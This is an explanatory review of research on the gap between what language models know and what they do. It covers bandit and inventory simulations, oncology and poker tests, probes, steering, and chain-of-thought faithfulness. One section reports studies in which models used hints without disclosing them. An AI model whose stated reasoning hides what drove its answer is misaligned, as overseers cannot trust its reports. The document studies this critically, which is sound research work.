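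In Sawyer and colleagues' second task, a text version of Alchemy, an agent has to learn hidden rules over several trials. The models struggled to improve from one trial to the next, but did improve when told to summarise their observations regularly. The researchers conclude that models have more trouble combining what they learn over time than choosing informative actions, which is consistent with the Battleship results.

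### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12. That triple fits their rule, but it also fits "even numbers" and "any increasing numbers", so they learn very little from the answer. Trying 1, 2, 3 is better because it fits only the last of these, which was the true rule.

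Jhaveri and colleagues ran a version of this game with many different rules. The model stated its current guess before each test, so the researchers could check whether the test fitted it. In all 11 setups, the models proposed fewer tests that contradicted their guess than tests that fitted it, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

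They then tried two prompts that help people. In one, they told the model to make its next triple the opposite of the last in some respect, and in the other, they asked it to find two complementary rules at once. The abstract gives an average rise in success from 42% to 56% with such prompts, but those figures match only the six setups with reasoning. In the five without it, the first prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models on tests produced with the first prompt. Without the prompt, the trained models also did better on the blicket task, though not as well as with it.

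Preferring tests that fit the current guess is sometimes reasonable, because such a test can prove the guess wrong if the true rule is narrower. The hidden rules here were mostly broad, which favours tests that contradict the guess. Letting the Qwen3 models reason also increased their success while lowering their share of contradicting tests, so that share is an incomplete measure of how well a model explores. Expected information gain would be a better measure because it depends on whether the plausible rules give different results for a test, not on which rule the model currently prefers.

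### When to stop

GPT-4o stopped too soon in the eight-object blicket task. It typically used about 19 of its 32 moves, even though its results under the AND rule still left dozens of explanations possible on average. More moves wouldn't necessarily have helped, since an agent that chooses poor tests can run many and learn little. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the models and prompts that used more moves tended to do worse. In the later study, the low test counts for o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model are weak evidence of stopping early, because they cover only solved problems and the best human explorers needed just 8.5 tests.

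In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) made stopping harder by changing the machine's rule partway through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes committed to an explanation that was out of date. A monitoring program reduced this, but it alerted the agent when the rule appeared to have changed, which is much of what the agent was supposed to discover.

Other agents have the opposite fault. In Battleship, Llama-4-Scout tended to spend all 15 questions early, leaving none for when it knew more about the board. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave tool-using agents a source that kept returning useless results. The agents recognised this, but without help they rarely stopped querying to give an answer, even after five useless results in a row. Giving them a fixed budget mostly made them stop at the deadline, so they were responding to the limit rather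 than the evidence. This is a knowing-doing gap as well as a stopping fault, because the agents kept querying after judging the results useless.

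## How often do models know the right action and take another?

Published rates range from under 1% of decisions to about three-quarters, and much of that spread comes from differences in how studies define knowing the right action and failing to take it. The highest rate comes from a bandit test in which Schmied and colleagues told a model to follow UCB. People misquote this test more often than any of the others.

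### Gemma and the UCB scores

Schmied and colleagues ran this test on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 model because the two smaller ones had trouble computing the UCB scores and marking them for software to find. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, a total of 3,200 decisions, and could write up to 2,048 tokens per decision. The prompt told it to write down the UCB algorithm, then compute the scores and act on them.

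Software then calculated the real UCB scores from the same record and compared them with what the model had written and done. A rationale counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the same button as the real calculation. The numbers didn't have to match, since the model was poor at logarithms and square roots. An action counted as optimal if it had the highest real score, as greedy if it had the highest score among the buttons tried so far, and as "other" otherwise. An action that was both optimal and greedy counted as optimal.

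These are the results as shares of all decisions:

| Rationale | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Incorrect | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The share of correct rationales is 87% in the paper's main text and 89% in its appendix, but the top row adds up to 90.3%. This discrepancy matters less than a common misreading of the 58.1%, which is a share of all decisions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model chose a different option in 58% of the cases it had worked out correctly, and the paper's wording invites this reading. Greedy actions make up 58.1/90.3, or 64%, of decisions with a correct rationale, which is the figure in the paper's introduction. If the "other" actions are included, the model failed to take the action indicated by its scores in 76% of those cases.

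The reasoning made some difference. Gemma took the optimal action 24% of the time after a correct rationale and 6% of the time after an incorrect one.

### Nearly all of the gap is about untried buttons

UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so it tries every button once before repeating any. If a model has tried four of ten buttons, the optimal action is one of the other six, and the greedy action is the best of the four. Once the model has tried all ten, the best button tried is also the best overall, and Schmied and colleagues would count it as optimal. An action can therefore count as greedy only while at least one button is untried.

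Every greedy action in the table, 65.3% of all decisions, was therefore a failure to try a new button. Schmied and colleagues measured the same behaviour as low action coverage, except that here the model had been told to do otherwise. In their conclusion, they call greediness and the knowing-doing gap independent failure modes, but by their own definitions the two mostly coincide in this test. Any failure to follow its scores after the model had tried every button must fall under "other", which covers at most 12% of the decisions with a correct rationale.

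The overlap also inflates the percentage. A button that the model passes over at step 12 is still untried at step 13, so the same mistake counts again. A model that tried six of ten buttons and then stayed with the best of them would be scored as taking six optimal actions and 44 greedy ones, even though it stopped exploring only once. The 3,200 decisions are therefore much weaker evidence than 3,200 independent tests.

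It also lets a model count as "knowing" the right kind of action without getting any arithmetic right. While some buttons are untried, the model only has to write an infinity sign next to them. In the example that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma had pressed blue four times, green seven times and no other button. It gave blue a score of 1.17 and green 1.47, when the formula gives 1.58 and 1.62. Neither error mattered, because it correctly gave the untried buttons infinite scores. It added "We'll explore these later", stated that green had the highest score, and chose green.

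The result still shows that Gemma's greediness doesn't come simply from not knowing about UCB, since the model wrote out the algorithm and the infinite scores, then chose a button it had already tried. In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues also used prompts to tell the model outright that it should prioritise untried buttons and that infinite scores always beat finite ones. They report similar findings but give no figures.

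Researchers could test whether the model also has a more general difficulty acting on its calculations by starting each run with every button already tried once. UCB would still often pick a button other than the one with the best average. If the model didn't pick the button it had scored highest in those rounds, reluctance to try something new couldn't fully explain the gap.

*PaperGuide* comes closer to such a test, because an agent can try its three arms in three steps. Qwen2.5-7B gave correct rationales in 13.7% of decisions and acted on 41.6% of those rationales. Picking an arm at random would be right about a third of the time, so the software probably found no usable scores in many of the rationales counted as incorrect. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the denominator. Qwen failed to act on 58% of its correct rationales and Gemma on 76%, but as a share of all decisions,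 these failures were 8% for Qwen and 69% for Gemma, mainly because Qwen so rarely gave a correct rationale.

### Ordering stock through hidden disruptions

Bandit tests are useful here because the right action is known exactly. In most practical tasks it isn't, and a bad result could mean either that the agent misread the situation or that it read the situation correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a business simulation designed to separate these two failures.

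The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Customers want about 20 units a week, and every unit the agent can't supply costs $20. Shipping by sea costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks or more. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit in stock or in transit costs another $1 a week.

The agent cannot directly observe six changing conditions: demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, the quality of deliveries, and the state of the Suez Canal. It sees only their symptoms on a weekly dashboard, and some are misleading. The scorecard always rates the supplier one level too high, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. Each week, the agent must write a rationale before its order goes through. A second language model reads the rationale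 and lists which of the six conditions the agent describes as current problems.

Deb and Krishnan scored each run against two other policies. The lower one is a simple rule that ignores every symptom and orders enough each week to bring stock and incoming goods up to about 93 units. The upper one is a Bayesian reference policy. It keeps a probability for every hidden state, updates it each week from the same dashboard the agent sees, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action from a short list. The score is

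$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}},$$

where C is the total cost of a run. In one run, the rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26. The disruptions don't depend on anything the agent does, so all three faced exactly the same ones.

The score means little unless the reference policy uses only the information available to the agent. If a port closes without warning, a policy that could foresee the closure would order early and save money, and an agent compared with it would score poorly for not acting on something it couldn't know. Deb and Krishnan point out that an earlier shop simulation, RetailBench, used a reference with such advance information, so the shortfalls it measured combine the effects of missing information and poor decisions.

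Four models played 50 runs each, with these results:

| Model | Disruptions detected | Mean skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

The models noticed disruptions about equally well, typically in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. Grok would have saved money in more than half of its runs by ignoring the dashboard and following the rule. DeepSeek beat the rule in most of its runs, but its average was negative and the lowest of all the models, so a minority of very expensive runs must account for it.

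Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on their beliefs, not at forming them, but their detection measure is too lenient to establish that. It counts a disruption as detected if the agent names it at any time after it starts, and it doesn't penalize false alarms. An agent that reported port trouble every week would be credited with detecting every port disruption immediately, and it might also waste a lot of money on protection. This matters most for DeepSeek and Grok, which named disruptions fastest and scored lowest. There is some evidence against false alarms for Claude Sonnet 5, because in the runs where it did worse than the rule, about nine in ten of its air orders came during a real disruption.

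An agent can also name a disruption without knowing how to respond to it. The reference policy uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, while the agents have only a description in words. For example, port congestion has an 85% chance of continuing each week, up to a limit of eight weeks, so it lasts about five weeks on average. An agent could identify the congestion at once but order too little because it expects the congestion to clear in a week. This test would record that wrong belief as a failure to act.

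Deb and Krishnan describe a similar run. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though many of them were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. Its shelves were empty for four weeks, each costing between $660 and $823, while the reference policy had kept placing modest orders that arrived as the port cleared. The model's action matched its reasoning, but that reasoning mistakenly treated the stuck units as stock it could count on.

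DeepSeek made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered 80 more by sea when 117 were already in transit. The costs continued after the closure ended, and the run finished with a skill of −1.45.

Deb and Krishnan also fault GPT-5.4 for underusing its tools. In 63% of the runs with serious quality problems, it never paid for an inspection, although it mentioned the problems. But an inspection costs $40, and a delivery of 20 units at the worst defect rate contains 1.2 faulty units on average. Inspection rescues about 70% of those, or 0.84 units. Even if each rescued unit saved $15 in repairs and a $20 lost sale, the benefit would be about $29. Skipping the inspection was probably right for most deliveries of that size, and GPT-5.4 had the best score of the four.

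### Why the stockout rate is a poor measure of the gap

*STOCKTAKE* also reports how often the agent ran out of stock in weeks when it correctly named a real disruption, which it calls the knowing-doing rate. The rate was 34% to 43% in the runs with long port congestion and rising demand. Part of it reflects how bad those weeks were, rather than the models' failure to act on correct diagnoses.

The evidence comes from comparing disrupted weeks that the agents diagnosed with ones they missed, across all the runs:

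| Model | Ran out of stock, diagnosed weeks | Ran out of stock, missed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Diagnosing a disruption is very unlikely to have made the agents run out more often. Deb and Krishnan explain that a severe disruption is both easier to notice and harder to get through without running out.

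Some of these stockouts were unavoidable by the time the agent could have known about the disruption. An order by sea takes at least three weeks and air freight can help only from week 11, so a correct diagnosis in week 10 can't prevent a stockout that week. During a seasonal rise, demand averages 30 units a week, which is more than air freight alone can supply. The natural comparison would be how often the reference policy ran out in the same weeks.

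The rate also fails to capture agents that sacrifice too much to protect themselves. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek ran out equally often in diagnosed weeks, but their mean skill scores differ by 0.85. This gap is better evidence that similar detection can lead to very different decisions, though each model played each run only once.

### Mentioning the right treatment

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much lower rate in medicine. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, they tested nine models on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment, 1,586 from US clinical guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the decisions, the model's reasoning contained the correct next step but its final answer wasn't scored as correct.

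The most cautious models had the largest gaps, with Qwen 3.6-Plus the highest at 9.1%. In a typical case, the guidelines allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one but asked for more information instead of choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, at 3.1%. It committed to an answer more readily, but often wrongly, and scored lowest of the nine models on the guideline questions, so its small gap doesn't indicate better judgement.

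Gemini's small gap partly reflects how few items it answered correctly. Both gaps are shares of all items, including those where the model never mentioned the correct step, so a model that mentions the correct step less often has fewer chances to show a gap. Qwen answered roughly 31% of all items correctly and Gemini roughly 17%. If their reasoning contained the correct step in every item they answered correctly, then Qwen failed to commit to that step in about 23% of the items where it mentioned it, and Gemini in about 16%. This rough estimate reduces the difference between them from threefold to about one and a half times.

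Mentioning a treatment is also weak evidence of knowing that it's the right one. A model that lists three treatments because it can't decide between them will often include the correct one. Some of the refusals to choose may have been reasonable, since Zhang and colleagues elsewhere include questions with several permitted treatments among those that require more information before acting. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of a sample of the scores, but they were checking how the final answers were scored, not whether the reasoning showed knowledge.

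### What counts as knowing?

The measured gap between what a model says and what it does can depend heavily on how researchers extract its stated decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em and compared their stated decisions with their actions. Software that searched the models' prose for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26% of Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions and 22% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The rates were 0.7% and 1.8% when the software instead read the decision from a labelled line that the prompt required. The prose often mentioned several possible actions before settling on one, and the software picked out the wrong one.

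The labelled line shows only that the models did what they had said they would do. To check their reasoning, Wang also asked for the steps before that line. The model had to estimate its chance of winning and the share of the pot it would have to pay, restate a rule for comparing the two, and then state its decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 42% and that share at 16.7%. Under the rule it had restated, it should have raised the bet, but it decided to call (match the current bet). Claude Haiku 4.5 made this kind of error in about 11% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, did so in 3%.

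Gemma's choice of green has the same structure. Its scores were highest for the untried buttons, but it concluded that green had the highest score and chose green. Schmied and colleagues treated the scores as the model's knowledge, so they counted a gap. If they had used the stated conclusion instead, they would have recorded a false belief that the model acted on. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single percentage for the "gap" doesn't show which one a study used.

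The studies differ in what they count as a failure to act, too:

| Test | What counts as knowing | What counts as not doing | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB bandit, Gemma2 27B | Scores that favour the right button | Choosing another button | 76% | Correct rationales |
| *STOCKTAKE*, long disruptions | Naming a real disruption | Running out of stock that week | 34–43% | Diagnosed weeks |
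| Cancer treatment | Reasoning that contains the right step | A final answer not scored as correct | 3.1–9.1% | All items |
| Poker, labelled decisions | Stating a decision | Taking a different action | 0.7–1.8% | Labelled decisions |

These rates don't show whether models act on their knowledge more reliably in oncology than in bandits, or whether the problem has shrunk since Gemma2, because the tests used different models and definitions. The recorded "knowledge" settles what the model should do next only in the bandit and poker tests. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the term "knowing-doing gap" to a model that writes a correct algorithm but can't execute it correctly. By that standard, a mistake in computing the UCB scores would be part of the gap, whereas Schmied and colleagues count it as a failure to know. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which compares thinking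 and non-thinking models on tool use, reports the share of cases with a correct judgement and a wrong action, minus the share with the reverse. A result of zero could therefore mean either no mismatches or equal shares of each kind.

All these tests also miss anything the model didn't write down. Deb and Krishnan treat the rationale as a lower bound on what a model knows, since an agent may keep track of a problem it never mentions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* avoids this limit by estimating beliefs from the model's internal activations, but the model may not use the information that a probe can read.

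## What goes wrong between correct reasoning and the action?

When Gemma2 gave the untried buttons infinite scores and then pressed green, something went wrong between the calculation and the button press. There are at least four possible explanations, and each would call for a different repair:

- The written reasoning doesn't drive the action. The model chooses by some other route, and the text is a commentary. If so, changing the reasoning should leave the action unchanged.
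- The right information is present inside the model, but the process that selects the action fails to use it. If so, a probe should be able to read the information just before the model acts, and a program acting on it should do better than the model.
- The model values something other than what the researchers assume, such as a reward now over a higher total later. If so, its "wrong" actions should follow a pattern that serves this other aim.
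- The gap is an artefact of how researchers parse answers, word prompts or train probes. If so, it should shrink when they measure it differently.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. Much of the recent evidence comes from activations, where researchers look for information that the model didn't write down.

### Why readable information may go unused

Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction, such as the probability that an opponent will play A. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the right answer and then test it on new ones.

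A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the answer, but not that the model works it out or that the answer affects what the model does. A probe could probably tell whether a bandit prompt was in English or French, but that doesn't mean the language affects which arm the model picks. Researchers also train the probe on many labelled examples of exactly one question, an advantage the model lacks.

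*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) answers this objection by noting that later parts of the network also begin by multiplying activations by learned weights, so they can easily read anything a linear probe can. This is a good argument that the model could use the information, but whether it does depends on the weights it learned in training.

Researchers usually test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and checking whether the action changes, a method called steering. If pushing the activations towards "the opponent will play A" makes the model respond as if this were true, the information probably affects its choice. A failure to steer is harder to interpret, because the model may store the same information in several places, or later layers may read it from a different combination of activations than the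 one the probe found.

### Playing against a predictable opponent

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in several games. In the simplest, two players each choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and up to 30 past rounds, and the model must answer with a single letter. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A probe estimated these probabilities from the model's activations just before the model answered. A program then picked the action with the higher expected payoff under that estimate.

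The program's choice would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure mostly measures how good the probe's estimate was, not how often the model chose badly. The main comparison scores the model on the probabilities it gave to both letters, so with two actions, the program earns more whenever it picks the better one and the model is less than certain of it. Even a model that gave the better action a 99% probability would earn slightly less than a program that always chose it.

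Llama scored 34.4% on a scale where random play scores 0% and the best possible play scores 100%. In a two-action game, that equals choosing the better action about 67% of the time, with games weighted by what was at stake. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the gap between Llama's play and the best possible play. The result also held when the researchers used each model's most likely action instead of its probabilities.

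The models failed to use helpful information, but that information may have been very simple. The opponent's probabilities are roughly the shares of A and B in the record. Sobotka and colleagues found that a linear predictor trained on features of the visible record estimated them nearly as well as the probe, although it did much worse on other hidden variables. The probe may therefore have detected little more than a tally of past moves. Llama could have played well with such a tally, but failing to use a tally is less surprising than forming a belief about the opponent and ignoring it.

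One cause of the poor play is a preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. They gave B a much lower probability when B was better, and they still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. This suggests a fault in action selection rather than a different goal, since it is hard to think of a goal that would depend on the letter.

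Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but didn't consistently improve their payoffs. This suggests that the problem isn't only that information fails to reach the decision. The models may also be bad at the short calculation that turns an estimate into a best reply. The prompt also warned that players might adapt their strategies, although this opponent never did, and that warning could have given the models a reason not to exploit the opponent's habits.

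Steering had a modest effect, moving the models' play towards the intended pattern in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another test, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to work out which from their payoffs. The probe identified the type less reliably than in easier versions of the task, but Llama chose the best reply more often, 94% of the time. A model can evidently act well in a way that the probe doesn't detect, so probe results are an imperfect guide to what the model acts on.

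The gap also depends on the model and the task. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. For this model, the researchers had to rely on its stated beliefs. The main experiments allowed no written reasoning, so they can't show whether reasoning drives the action.

### Deciding when to use a calculator

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied whether models call a tool when they need one. They gave four small Qwen3 and Llama models 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search tool. They counted the tool as necessary if the model answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, the models made the wrong choice on 26.5–54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of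 the factual questions.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call the tool. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the model called the tool whenever it recognised a need, the two directions should be similar. They were partly aligned in some middle layers, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. In the late layers at the end of the question, where the model produces its next token, they were nearly orthogonal, so moving the activations along one direction would barely change the other probe's output.

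The researchers also traced where each error arose. In most cases, the first probe correctly identified whether the model needed the tool, but the model did the opposite. They conclude that the models usually recognise the need but fail to act on it.

That conclusion assumes that the probe's output reflects what the model itself recognizes. But the probe was trained to predict the true need, so a more accurate probe would classify more errors as failures to act and fewer as failures of recognition. An accurate classifier with no access to the model's activations would produce the same pattern. The probe may also have detected how hard the problem was rather than any assessment by the model of its own limits. It worked better on arithmetic, where long expressions look difficult, than on factual questions, where the wording reveals little about difficulty.

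The right angle between the probe directions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If needing a tool and calling one are only loosely related in a model's behaviour, probes for them will tend to find different directions, so the angle partly restates the mismatch instead of explaining it. A model might also use information about need in its middle layers and no longer represent it in the same form by the time it produces a token.

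The researchers then used the first probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when the probe indicated that the model needed the tool and blocking it otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 41.6% to 9.4%. But never calling the calculator would have cut it to about 14%, because Qwen needed the calculator for only about 14% of the problems. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence that the probe helps. Its error rate fell from 37.8% to 14.8%, while never calling the calculator would have been wrong about 41% of the time and always calling it about 59%.

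A preference for checking work could also explain some of this. About 92% of Qwen3-8B's errors on arithmetic were unnecessary tool calls. These calls don't necessarily make the answer worse, so a model that preferred to check its work would look the same as one that ignored its ability to solve the problem without the tool.

### Missed medical emergencies

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases and asked it to identify hazards and recommend what to do. Of these cases, 144 contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. By their count, the model detected 65 of the 144 (45.1%), while a probe trained on its activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtract the first figure from the second and describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

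The subtraction is meaningless because the two figures measure different things. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. A detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, and the same probe could detect anywhere from none of the hazards to all of them, depending on the cut-off score for raising an alarm.

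The probe's accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases, so the probe found at least 129 of the 144 hazards (90%) and raised at most 15 false alarms, compared with the model's 40. The probe therefore did much better than the model's scored output, though this doesn't show that the model knew what the probe could read.

About half of the apparent misses came from the scoring software. It looked for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model was advising a care coordinator and often recommended contacting the patient's provider instead. When Basu and colleagues used a better list of phrases, the detection rate rose to 72.9% and the number of missed hazards fell from 79 to 39.

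Some of the probe's success may also come from differences in writing style. Its AUROC was already 96% at the first layer, before the network had done much processing, so the words in the message may have been enough to separate most cases. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's writing from real messages would be right 80% of the time, although the probe did considerably better than that.

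The researchers tried to correct the model by steering. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 apparent misses but spoiled 4 of the 65 detections. Another method, which set 20 hazard-related features to the levels seen in correctly detected cases, changed no outcomes. Since about half of the misses were due to the choice of phrases, some of the 19 corrections may have been changes in wording. The study is good evidence that measurement can create much of a knowing-doing gap. The other 39 misses could come from a failure to use information, but the probe can't establish that.

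### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates three requirements. The reasoning is necessary if changing it changes the answer, sufficient if it determines the answer, and complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.

The best-known failures are of completeness, where the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models disclosed using hints in only 1–20% of cases, and a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models that found faithfulness rates of 39.7–89.9%. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information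 Flow*, a misleading hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same, so the reasoning can't be the whole cause of the answer.

A model that doesn't mention a hint it used usually writes reasoning that supports its answer, whereas Gemma's choices in the bandit task contradicted the scores it had written. Hint tests show that an answer can have causes outside the written reasoning, but they don't explain why a model would act against that reasoning.

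Reasoning that agrees with a model's answer may not have produced it, because the model could reach the answer directly and write consistent steps as an explanation (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026). Researchers therefore intervene on the reasoning text to test whether the answer depends on it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the standard methods, which include asking for an answer before any reasoning, inserting mistakes, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that results from such tests on Claude models varied considerably by task.

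Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, link this variation to difficulty. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. They conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model, and matters more as the task gets harder.

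The kind of alteration also mattered. On one hard arithmetic task, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while inserting misleading sentences did so at most 24.2% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Jia and Mu's estimate that difficulty accounts for nearly all of the variation they could explain.

The evidence is also stronger that reasoning matters on hard tasks than that it doesn't matter on easy ones. After the altered step, the model still had the question and its earlier correct steps, and it could write new reasoning to recover from the mistake. Such a recovery doesn't mean that the text had no influence, because a model that reads its work and fixes an error is using the text.

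### Separating poor information from poor choice

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the study that tracked how early a model settles on an action, tested sequential decisions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. They showed the model the whole grid at every step and recorded 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

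An agent may act badly because it doesn't know what situation it is in, or because it chooses badly given what it believes about the situation. To separate these two causes, suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to being in state X and 0.3 to being in state Y. Each state has its own action, worth 1 in that state and 0 in the other.

If the agent knew the state, it would always get 1. Without knowing, its best choice is the action for X, which is worth 0.7 on average. Suppose it takes the action for Y instead, which is worth 0.3. Its expected regret, compared with knowing the state and choosing correctly, is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. This has two parts:

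- The belief-action gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the loss from not taking the best action under its beliefs.
- The value of perfect information is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the loss from not knowing the state.

An agent that took the action for X would have no belief-action gap but would still have an expected regret of 0.3. In general, if Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, a_t is the action taken, and E is an average over the agent's beliefs about the state, then

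$$\text{regret} = \underbrace{\max_a E[Q(s,a)] - E[Q(s,a_t)]}_{\text{belief-action gap}} + \underbrace{E[\max_a Q(s,a)] - \max_a E[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{value of perfect information}}.$$

Unlike regret in a bandit, which uses the arms' true mean rewards, this uses estimates of the model's own beliefs and values. Okcu and colleagues estimated beliefs with probes that read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated values by inverse reinforcement learning, which finds values under which the observed actions are likely. Their method assumed that the agent tends to move to whichever neighbouring state it values most.

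They did the calculation twice, once for actions they forced the model to choose without reasoning and once for actions it chose after reasoning.

| Measure | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Exact position correct, states new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |

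The belief-action gap fell by 43%, even though the probes decoded the agent's position less precisely. On states outside the probes' training data, it fell by 37%. At face value, reasoning helped the model choose actions that matched its beliefs rather than form more accurate beliefs, which would suggest that the problem lies in action selection.

But the values come from the same behaviour they are supposed to explain, and the value model explains it poorly. In new states, it predicted only 45.2% of actions after reasoning and 29.2% without reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Any action the value model fails to explain can add to the gap, whatever its real cause. The researchers also fitted separate value models for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the actions after reasoning were easier to fit or because the two sets of values had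 different scales.

Some evidence suggests that a simpler account of the model's aims would fit better. When the researchers checked which move the model preferred during reasoning, that move lay on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 45.2%, since more than one move can lie on a shortest route, but it suggests that the inferred values miss much of the model's aims.

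The probes' estimates of the model's beliefs are doubtful too. The model could see the whole grid, so perfect information about its state should have been worth almost nothing. When asked which neighbouring cells were blocked in 15 states, the model was right every time, while the probes made mistakes. Much of the measured uncertainty may therefore come from errors in the probes.

In the three clearest examples of a gap, which don't depend on these estimates, the model tried to walk into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the separate question may have led the model to use information it had not used when choosing its move.

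### Swapping the reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the text affects the action. In the tests that cut off the reasoning, the model's preferred action changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. The average probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model therefore wasn't usually justifying a choice it had made at the start, though it may have been justifying a settled choice in the second half.

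These changes in preference rarely came with a change in the model's factual answers. On 161 occasions, its preference switched from a move on a shortest route to a worse move, and in 66 of them its answers about nearby walls, the key and the door were all still correct. Those 66 cases may not be failures to act on knowledge, because the model could know what was nearby without knowing the best route. It might have made a planning mistake and then acted on it consistently.

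In the most direct test, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the inserted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the prompt. It mostly followed the reasoning, even though the grid in the prompt showed a different situation.

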